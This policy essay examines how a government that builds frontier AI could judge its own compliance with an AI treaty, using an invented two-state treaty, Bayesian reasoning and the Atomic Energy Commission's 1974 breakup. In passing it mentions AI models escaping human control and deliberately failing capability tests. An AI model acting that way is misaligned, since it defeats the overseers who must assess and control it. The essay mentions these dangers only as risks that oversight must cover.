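# Government as Both Frontier AI Developer and Judge of Its Own Treaty Compliance

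## What it means for a government to build frontier AI and certify its own compliance

A national AI program is a project in which a government owns or directs development of the most capable AI systems. Companies build those systems today, but politicians and advisers in the United States have proposed several kinds of government project. Washington and Beijing began talks on the risks of advanced AI in 2026. If a government ran such a program and also signed a treaty limiting it, an office within that government would have to report whether its own employer's program kept to the limits.

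Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A party to an agreement self-certifies when it formally states that it is following the rules. Taxpayers do this when they sign a tax return, and tax offices can accept most returns without auditing them because they have the power to audit any of them.

A compliance body checks whether a program keeps the rules and reports what it finds. As the term is used here, it belongs to the state that runs the program, and its staff can in principle enter the building and read the logs. Verification is how one treaty party learns whether another is keeping the agreement, through means such as satellite photographs, inspections, intelligence and exchanges of data. The state doing the verifying usually has no direct access to the building or the logs. It can use a compliance body's findings, but only if it has some reason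 to believe them.

### Developer, regulator and treaty party

As a developer of AI, a government hires researchers, buys chips and decides when to train a model. As a regulator, it sets rules for anyone developing AI on its territory and punishes breaches. As a party to a treaty, it must account to another state for AI development within its borders, whoever does it.

When companies build frontier AI, a government can hold only the second and third of these roles. A company that hides a training run deceives its own government as well as the foreign one, and both governments have a reason to uncover it. A government that runs a national AI program holds all three roles.

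| Roles held together | Where their interests part | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and regulator | The developer gains from speed; the regulator must be willing to stop or delay the work | Yes |
| Developer and treaty party | The developer gains from secrecy and from going past the limit; the treaty party owes the other state prompt and accurate notice | Yes |
| Regulator and treaty party | Both need to know what the developer is doing, though a breach found at home becomes an admission abroad | Only sometimes |

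The first pairing led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The second receives less attention because it arises only once a treaty exists. It is also harder to fix by reorganization, because even if Congress moved the regulator into a separate agency, the United States would still be both the treaty party and the owner of the program.

A government that regulates AI companies while answering to a treaty partner has a conflict of interest even if it builds no AI itself. It may want to shield a firm that matters to its economy or armed forces, and may keep quiet about what its inspectors find there. Ordinary arms control has the same weakness, and a government AI program would make it worse.

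### Who builds frontier AI, and who wants that to change

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described frontier development as mainly private, with very little government oversight. An executive order President Biden issued in 2023 required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of any tests of that model for dangerous abilities. Companies did not have to run any particular test or report that a particular ability had appeared. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the federal government still has a testing office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

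The best-known proposal for a government project came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted the case for a large national effort but rejected the Manhattan Project, a secret military program with one product, as the model. They preferred the Apollo program, which was public and civilian and had a similar cost. Each program took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to some $100 billion a year in today's economy. They argued that a secret, centralized project would concentrate power in a few hands and could feed a race with China that the United States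 might lose.

Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safety features to make a centralized government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a side on whether a government should start one. The features include rules for pausing development, a board with binding authority from Congress, internal audit, and a team to develop technology for verifying international limits on AI. The board could approve or refuse the training of a new model. It would also be part of the project's leadership, so on questions of treaty compliance it would be judging a project it helped to run.

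She also pointed out that a government could take control without buying anything. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and can direct the supply of materials and facilities. The government might make frontier training impossible anywhere else by claiming enough of the country's computing power for its own project. Whether the law could be used this way in practice is disputed. The possibility is one reason to define a national AI program to include projects the government directs as well as those it owns.

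Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) traced that year's renewed calls for nationalization to Anthropic's warning that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Senator Bernie Sanders argued for a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies. Thierer cited press reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. He distinguished "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He opposed both because he thought political decisions would displace competition, and he believed general taxes and regulation could meet the same concerns.

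Soft forms of government involvement, such as part ownership, matter more for treaty compliance than their name suggests. A government that owns half of an AI company might not choose its training runs, but it loses money when a rule delays one. As a regulator, it would therefore share some of the developer's interest in speed well before anyone started a Manhattan Project for AI.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

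The US and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first conversation during trade negotiations in New York in September, according to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days.

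*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on September 25 that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the administration published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two sides to tell each other about incidents (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*). Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two governments' texts differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which was "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

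The channel was set up without public rules. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quoted no one calling the summit a breakthrough, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

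Chinese negotiators had hoped to settle some of these details in November. They told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that specific problems would come up at the next session. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested an agenda: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a state must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. The American side was warier of rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's report on Bessent's November speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on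 AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on November 11 that Bessent expected the Shenzhen talks to cover the direct alert channel and methods of testing models.

It is not clear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. In an interview the next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention a session of the dialogue or any definition of an incident. In a November 24 opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the next exchange as scheduled for November and gave no outcome. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

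Bessent has described the understanding between the United States and China on military AI inconsistently, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover the training or testing of models. No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force between the two countries.

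### One project or several companies

A state that runs a single AI project would plausibly be an easier treaty partner than one whose AI industry is private. A state that promises limits on behalf of several companies must first pass laws to bind them, then watch each one, and perhaps fight some of them in court over access to trade secrets, whereas a state with one project can simply order it to comply. The other side would have fewer sites to watch and one chain of command to hold responsible, and if the two governments agreed to pause, the people who signed could stop the work themselves.

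All of this makes it easier for a government to keep its promise, but it does less to help the other state tell whether the promise has been kept. The secrecy that Chessen and Martell feared in a Manhattan-style project would make checking even harder.

The merger also removes the government's distance from the developer. When a private company breaks a treaty limit, its government can investigate, fine the company and report the breach abroad as someone else's wrongdoing that it has corrected. If the government's own program breaks the limit, reporting the breach means admitting its own wrongdoing. Officials would have to report on their colleagues, and possibly on a decision that the head of government had approved. The single chain of command that makes it easy to order a pause also makes it easy to order a breach and conceal it.

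### An invented treaty

No real agreement contains the duties that would test this arrangement, so an invented one will serve from here on. Two rival states, A and B, each run a national AI program. They agree to do the following:

- notify each other of any training run above 10^26 operations;
- test every such model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it internally;
- report serious incidents to each other within 72 hours.

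An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The threshold of 10^26 operations is the one in the revoked American order. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, a cluster of 30,000 performs 1.2 × 10^19 a second and reaches the threshold after about 96 days. A run of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, but the exact total appears only in the program's own records. The threshold is also crude. Hastings-Woodhouse preferred to count "effective compute", which also allows for better algorithms, since a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model from fewer operations. A program could therefore stay below the threshold and still build something the other state would want to know about.

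The testing duty applies before internal use because a government program might never release its best model, and a rule that took effect at public release would then never apply. Some dangers can also arise before the public has heard of the model. Hastings-Woodhouse listed theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), misuse by its developers, and escape from human control. Theft and loss of control both count as serious incidents under the invented treaty. The treaty also sets a 72-hour limit, while no deadline of this kind has been made public for the real US-China channel.

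Suppose State A plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, and so sends no notice. The model keeps improving, and in the final weeks the engineers extend the run past the threshold. If a company had done this, its engineers would report their tally to a regulator with no stake in the model, and the regulator would pass it to the foreign ministry, which would notify State B. In a national AI program, the engineers who keep the tally, the officials who check it and the diplomats who send the notice all answer to the same head of government, who may well have asked for the extension.

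## How the conflict of interest weakens a certificate

Suppose the invented treaty also requires each state to certify once a year that it has kept its duties. State A's extended training run used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, 10% over the threshold, and State A did not notify State B. An office in State A now has to draft the certificate. AI companies already publish reports on whether they have kept their own safety rules, and those reports show where a developer's interest can influence this kind of assessment.

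### From the treaty's wording to the signature

The office starts by reading the treaty. The engineers used 9 × 10^25 operations as planned, then 2 × 10^25 more in an extension that began from a saved copy of the model. If these count as two training runs, neither crosses the threshold and State A owed no notice. A neutral reader would probably count one run, but the treaty does not define "run".

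California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework prescribed for models with high cybersecurity risk (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Whichever side was right, OpenAI was judging its own compliance by interpreting a rule it had written.

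Someone must also choose what to measure. OpenAI had no definitive test of a model's ability to work alone, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. A developer that picks the test can pick a lenient one without misstating any result. Developers sometimes lean towards caution instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as high-risk in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The invented treaty leaves the same choice open, because it requires tests for dangerous abilities but doesn't specify which tests.

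The office also needs data, which only the program has. If the program's logs leave out a tenth of the chips, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations will appear as 9.9 × 10^25, and an honest official would sign the certificate. Small mistakes can also favor the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models could automate research and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the report, but judged that the report's own evidence was inadequate to show this.

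Results often fall close to the threshold. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and in August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, it allowed that the real figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

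The argument continued into November, when Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same rule and METR's findings that the company had already met it. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Competent people with much of the same evidence had disagreed for a few days over a yes-or-no question, which is the kind of question a treaty certificate answers.

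The last decision is what to report, and when. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something was missing. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a favorable review is still weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

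For State A, timing matters most with incidents. If the 72 hours start when officials confirm an incident, they can delay the deadline by a week by taking that long to confirm it.

The certificate can fail even if none of these steps goes badly wrong. If evidence of a violation has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of the five steps (reading, measuring, supplying data, judging and reporting), and the steps are independent, the chance that it survives all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The state would then issue a clean certificate in about two out of three cases of violation.

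### Lying, honest bias and not looking

The best measurements of false certification come from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to take the same readings at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent were over it in the independent readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the independent ones. If plants had been keeping their emissions just low enough to pass, both sets of readings would have clustered there, so the researchers concluded that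 auditors were making figures up.

Many of those auditors had probably never taken a measurement. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. People can also fail to check without intending to deceive. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted the company's disclosure that its classifiers (automated filters that screen for misuse) had an eleven-month gap in the area of chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. An official who similarly has not checked can truthfully certify that he knows of no violation.

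Honest bias is harder to catch than either, because the person who signs the certificate believes it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to see how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments that separated participants' public statements from their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party swayed the private judgments too, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Similarly, the engineers who extended State A's run may sincerely think of it as two runs.

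These problems need different remedies. Surprise checks and penalties can deter an official from lying, and requiring him to record every check he made makes it harder for him to avoid looking. Neither does much about an official who sincerely believes that an ambiguous case complies with the treaty, so someone without the conflict of interest has to make that judgment. Requiring officials to declare their conflict may even backfire. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, noted earlier research in which people who had disclosed a conflict felt licensed to act on it, which made their bias worse.

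### How far a clean certificate should move a rival

State B cannot see which of these things has happened. It can ask how often it would receive a clean certificate if State A were complying, and how often if State A were violating. Call State B's initial belief that State A is complying p, the chance of a clean certificate from a compliant state a, and the chance of one from a violating state b. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, State B's belief after a clean certificate should be

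pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The numerator is the probability that State A complies and certifies. The denominator adds the probability that it violates and certifies anyway. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to p, and State B learns nothing from the certificate. The result is the same whether b is high because officials lie, deceive themselves or never check.

These numbers are illustrative. State B starts 70 percent confident (p = 0.7), and a compliant state gets a clean certificate 98 percent of the time (a = 0.98). An office inside the program would certify 90 percent of violations as clean (b = 0.9), and an independent body would certify 30 percent (b = 0.3). The middle row is for a rival that thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the supposedly independent body really is independent, and otherwise expects it to behave like the program's own office. For that rival, b is 0.25 × 0.3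 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.75.

| Who certifies | b | Belief after a clean certificate | Belief if no clean certificate comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own office | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| A body with a one in four chance of being independent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| An independent body | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Self-certification raises State B's confidence by two percentage points. Certification by the independent body raises it by 18 points, but most of that gain disappears if State B doubts the body's independence as much as in the middle row. Even the independent body leaves State B with a good deal of doubt. To bring State B to 95 percent confidence, a body would have to certify no more than about 12 percent of violations as clean.

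The Gujarat figures allow a rough real-world estimate of b, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator. For airborne particles, b is about 0.88, close to the invented figure for self-certification. If a regulator knew that 41 percent of plants were within the limit, a clean audit would raise the estimated chance that a particular plant complied from 41 percent to only 44 percent.

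Duflo and her colleagues then changed the auditors' incentives. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Across all pollutants, b fell from about 0.65 to about 0.14 on the same assumption. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The treated plants also cut their pollution. The experiment did not test the changes separately, so it cannot show which mattered most.

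In Gujarat, the researchers and the state regulator were independent of the plants and wanted accurate readings. A national AI program lacks such an outside authority. In State A, the government that owns the program would also assign the auditors, pay them and order the surprise checks.

### Independence during a violation

The one in four in the middle row of the table is the chance that the body is independent if State A is violating the treaty. State B could easily use the wrong number here. Suppose a compliant government leaves the body alone 90 percent of the time, because it has nothing to hide, and a violating one does so only 25 percent of the time. Averaged over State B's initial belief, the body is independent about 70 percent of the time. If State B used this average, its updated belief would be 0.83 instead of 0.75. The average is misleading because b is the chance of independence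 only in a violating state, and a government willing to break a treaty is also more willing to pressure the people who would report it.

An overseer's long record of working without interference is weaker evidence than it looks. If the government has complied with the treaty for ten years, the record only shows how it treats an overseer with no bad news, which is little evidence of what would happen in the week the overseer found a hidden training run.

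Politicians sometimes attack an overseer openly. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of an independent commission that drew election districts, with the governor alleging bias toward the other party. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) calls this a rare case of a visible confrontation. Usually the threat of dismissal is enough, because commissioners can guess what would get them dismissed and avoid it. Politicians can also rig a body earlier, when they choose its members and write its powers. State B would see a dismissal, but it might not see that commissioners were avoiding one or that the body had been rigged from the start.

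### No one should judge their own case

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* ("no one should be judge in his own case") goes back at least to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. In Bonham's Case of 1610, the English judge Edward Coke held that a college of physicians could not punish unlicensed doctors while acting as "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. James Madison wrote that a man's interest would certainly bias his judgment and might well corrupt his integrity, so the concern applies to honest officials as well as dishonest ones.

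Thomas Hobbes added that, in fairness, if one party may judge its own case, the other must have the same right. He also held that nobody can be obliged to trust an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory, even if the arbitrator could not help having that interest. State B is asked to trust such an arbitrator when it receives State A's certificate.

Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a misleading half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries, judges rule on the limits of their own power, and many agencies investigate, prosecute and decide the same cases. Sometimes nobody impartial is available, so any arrangement makes someone a judge in their own case. In other cases, impartiality would require too much money or sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence or readiness to act. He wants designers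 to weigh what one more safeguard would add to those already in place against its drawbacks.

Unless State A and State B create a joint body that both trust, a conflict of interest is unavoidable because each state will be judging itself or its rival. State B is no more neutral than State A, since it may gain by alleging violations or by using inspections to learn secrets. Within State A, however, the government can choose whether the office that judges compliance reports to the program's director.

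Expertise is the strongest reason to let the program judge itself. The people best able to tell one training run from two, or to spot when a model has deliberately failed a test, mostly work for developers, and an outsider without their experience could miss an obvious violation. A compliance body could hire some of these people, but they would have friends in the program and might hope to return to it.

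Speed is also a reason for self-reporting in urgent cases. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors partly by arguing that a well-timed offer might end a rebellion while a legislature was still assembling. Engineers will likewise know of a stolen model before any board can meet, and with a 72-hour deadline it makes sense for them to send the first notice themselves. This argument doesn't extend to the yearly certificate, which isn't urgent.

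Cost is a minor consideration for a compliance body. If it employed 300 people at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $150 million, or 0.15 percent of a program on the $100 billion scale that Chessen and Martell described.

Vermeule compares mutual self-judging to local tennis tournaments, where players in the early rounds call the balls on their own side of the net because referees are expensive. Each player has a reason to be fair, since the other can retaliate with bad calls. The arrangement is fragile because players favor themselves even when they mean to cooperate, and they have less to fear from retaliation as the match nears its end. Two states that certify themselves would be in a worse position, because a tennis player can at least see where the ball landed. A state that thought it was close to a decisive lead in AI might also fear retaliation less, as players do near the end of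 a match.

Vermeule mainly asks which arrangement will produce good decisions, and an expert office inside the program might well reach the right answer. But the certificate also has to convince someone who doubts it, which his trade-offs do not capture. In a post disagreeing with Vermeule, the legal blog Take Care made this point about a president's power to dismiss people investigating him. Even an innocent president, it argued, could hardly persuade doubters if he could choose to shut down the investigation. A compliant State A with a captive compliance office would have the same trouble.

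### Why the power to embarrass carries information

State A could deal with this by creating a body that can embarrass it. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would hurt a dishonest party more than an honest one. Any government can easily promise to comply, so State B learns very little from the promise. A government that gives inspectors access to the logs and lets them publish what they find takes a greater risk if the logs show violations.

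The table's figures for the independent body show how large the difference could be. A compliant government would fail to get a clean certificate 2 percent of the time, through error, and a violating government would fail 70 percent of the time. Suppose failing to get one harms a government ten times as much as being believed benefits it. A compliant government then expects to lose a fifth of what it gains from being believed, so the body is worth having. A violating government expects to lose seven times what it could gain, so it would rather not have the body. State B can therefore learn something from a government's decision to create an independent body, even before the body issues any certificates.

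The signal is weaker if the government can easily withdraw the risk. A state might set up a strong body while it was complying, then decide to cheat and deny the body staff or stop answering its questions. Rules that make such moves public preserve part of the signal's value, because State B can treat a dismissal or a missed publication date as a bad sign. METR's right to disclose that a company had redacted its findings works the same way.

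State B should also be careful about how it interprets a refusal. A compliant government may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, above all the fear that they will leak the methods behind its best models. If concerns about secrecy discourage honest and dishonest governments alike from accepting an inspection body, the absence of one is only weak evidence of cheating.

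## Why the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made US nuclear weapons from 1947. From 1954 it also promoted nuclear power and decided whether private reactors were safe. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave civilian nuclear safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split is the closest American precedent for giving a national AI program a judge who does not work for the developer, as it would need.

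### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a monopoly on atomic energy. The AEC owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it, though contractors did most of the work. In 1952 the agency had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000 (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The law did not allow private reactors, so no one needed to regulate them.

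In 1954 Congress opened atomic energy to private companies. It told the AEC to encourage them and to protect the public from the hazards of their reactors, while continuing its weapons work. Fear of losing a race to develop nuclear power was a major reason for the law. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, warned that other countries would drift towards the Soviet Union if it developed nuclear power first. Another, Willard Libby, thought the great danger was that needless regulation would stop the industry from getting started. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) includes both remarks. Walker was the historian of the NRC, which gained from the split, but he also credits the AEC with careful work on safety.

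The AEC's jobs soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to show the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

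The commissioners offered the experts' report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, their overseer in Congress, only if the committee would keep it confidential. They refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In August they voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit with such questions unsettled, but he said that waiting might delay a very important program. The finished reactor partially melted down in 1966, injuring nobody.

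According to Walker, AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors, so Vance and his colleagues could reach this result without lying.

### The separation of 1961

After the Detroit dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered a separate regulatory agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people. Congress instead made licensing more open, passing a 1957 law that made the expert panel's reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked both rules but accepted them because the same law included an accident insurance scheme that it badly wanted for the industry.

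Until 1961, the AEC's regulatory staff answered to the general manager, who also ran the development programs. That year the commission put the staff under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the five commissioners, so the engineers reviewing reactors no longer worked under the official responsible for getting them built.

The same five commissioners still controlled both the regulatory and development staffs, however. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, found that many of the AEC's critics accepted that the staffs were separate but objected to this shared control. Regulation was also a small part of the commissioners' work. In 1969 it accounted for $9 million, or 3.8 percent, of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, and by 1974 its share had risen only to 14 percent. The Senate Committee on Government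 Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), which gives these figures, called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished".

Citizens who tried to take part in licensing saw little sign of a separation. The regulatory staff typically spent about a year reviewing an application and settling problems with the utility before the public hearing. By then the staff usually favored the permit, and the AEC rarely refused one. Gross reports that opponents regarded the process as a "stacked deck". After one public debate, a student said that the radiation expert from an AEC laboratory sounded good but nobody could believe him because he worked for the government. The student had no particular objection to the expert's evidence, and an internal reorganization would not have changed his mind.

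### Safety research and the cooling tests

The 1961 reform also left safety research with the development side, so the regulators depended on the developers for evidence. This mattered most for emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that molten fuel in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last barrier. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at close to full scale.

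The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident. It diverted money from that project and other safety research to the breeder reactor, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and its expert panel. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder a national priority. Poor management and a design change delayed the test reactor further.

In small preliminary experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core electrically, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the coolant ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee, which the law required it to keep fully informed. At the time, Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor,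 and utilities were pressing for faster licenses.

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new group of critics, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. Hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, finally took safety research away from the reactor development division but did not give it to the regulatory staff.

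The danger may have been smaller than the critics believed. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed from a real core in other ways. The hearings led to a rule that, according to Walker, made small but important changes. An agency with nothing else at stake could have published the results in early 1971 and said how little they proved. Because the AEC kept them secret, an inconclusive test looked like proof that the agency was hiding a disaster.

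### Accident estimates and dissenting scientists

The AEC had already suppressed an estimate of the damage a reactor accident might do. In 1957 it published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study calculating that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven to update the figures for the larger plants utilities were planning. The new results were worse, and the AEC decided not to publish a report. In 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee, in general terms, that an accident at a large reactor could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, after an opponent of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

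The dispute over radiation is a harder case, because the AEC probably had the stronger scientific argument. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, calculated that 17,000 extra cancers a year would result if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. They later raised this to 32,000. The AEC replied that the whole population could not possibly receive that dose, which was set for someone standing at a plant's fence all year. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC.

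Earlier in 1969, Tamplin had written a rebuttal of another scientist's claim that fallout from weapons tests had killed hundreds of thousands of infants. AEC officials urged him to publish the rebuttal without his own, much lower, estimate of the deaths, but he refused. Livermore later cut his staff. He and Gofman called this a reprisal, which the AEC denied. In June 1971, the AEC proposed making its guidelines for radioactive releases about a hundred times stricter, despite protests from industry and many radiation specialists. Many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new guidelines.

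### Calvert Cliffs

The AEC's other major defeat of 1971 concerned environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC feared that full reviews would slow licensing, so it proposed to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to let its licensing boards consider environmental issues only if someone raised them, and to put off any review until March 1971.

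Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued the AEC. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The AEC had interpreted a vague duty to suit its program, much as State A's office might count one training run as two. In this case, an outside body had the power to overrule the agency.

James Schlesinger, who took over from Seaborg that summer, decided with his fellow commissioners not to appeal. In October he told industry executives that the AEC would no longer fight their battles and would act as a referee. But the number of contested hearings kept rising. Schlesinger could change the commission's attitude, but he was still running the breeder program while also regulating the industry.

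### What the 1974 Act moved and what it left

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two agencies that replaced the AEC opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the AEC's licensing and regulatory work. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) received everything else: the laboratories, the breeder reactor program, uranium enrichment, naval reactors and the weapons plants. ERDA also took over research on coal, solar and geothermal energy from other agencies. It became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

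The Nixon administration's bill would have renamed the AEC as a nuclear energy commission and let the sitting commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted to abolish the AEC so that every member of the new commission would need Senate confirmation, and the final law did abolish it. The committee also insisted that the regulator have its own research staff, so the NRC got three offices, for reactors, nuclear materials, and research.

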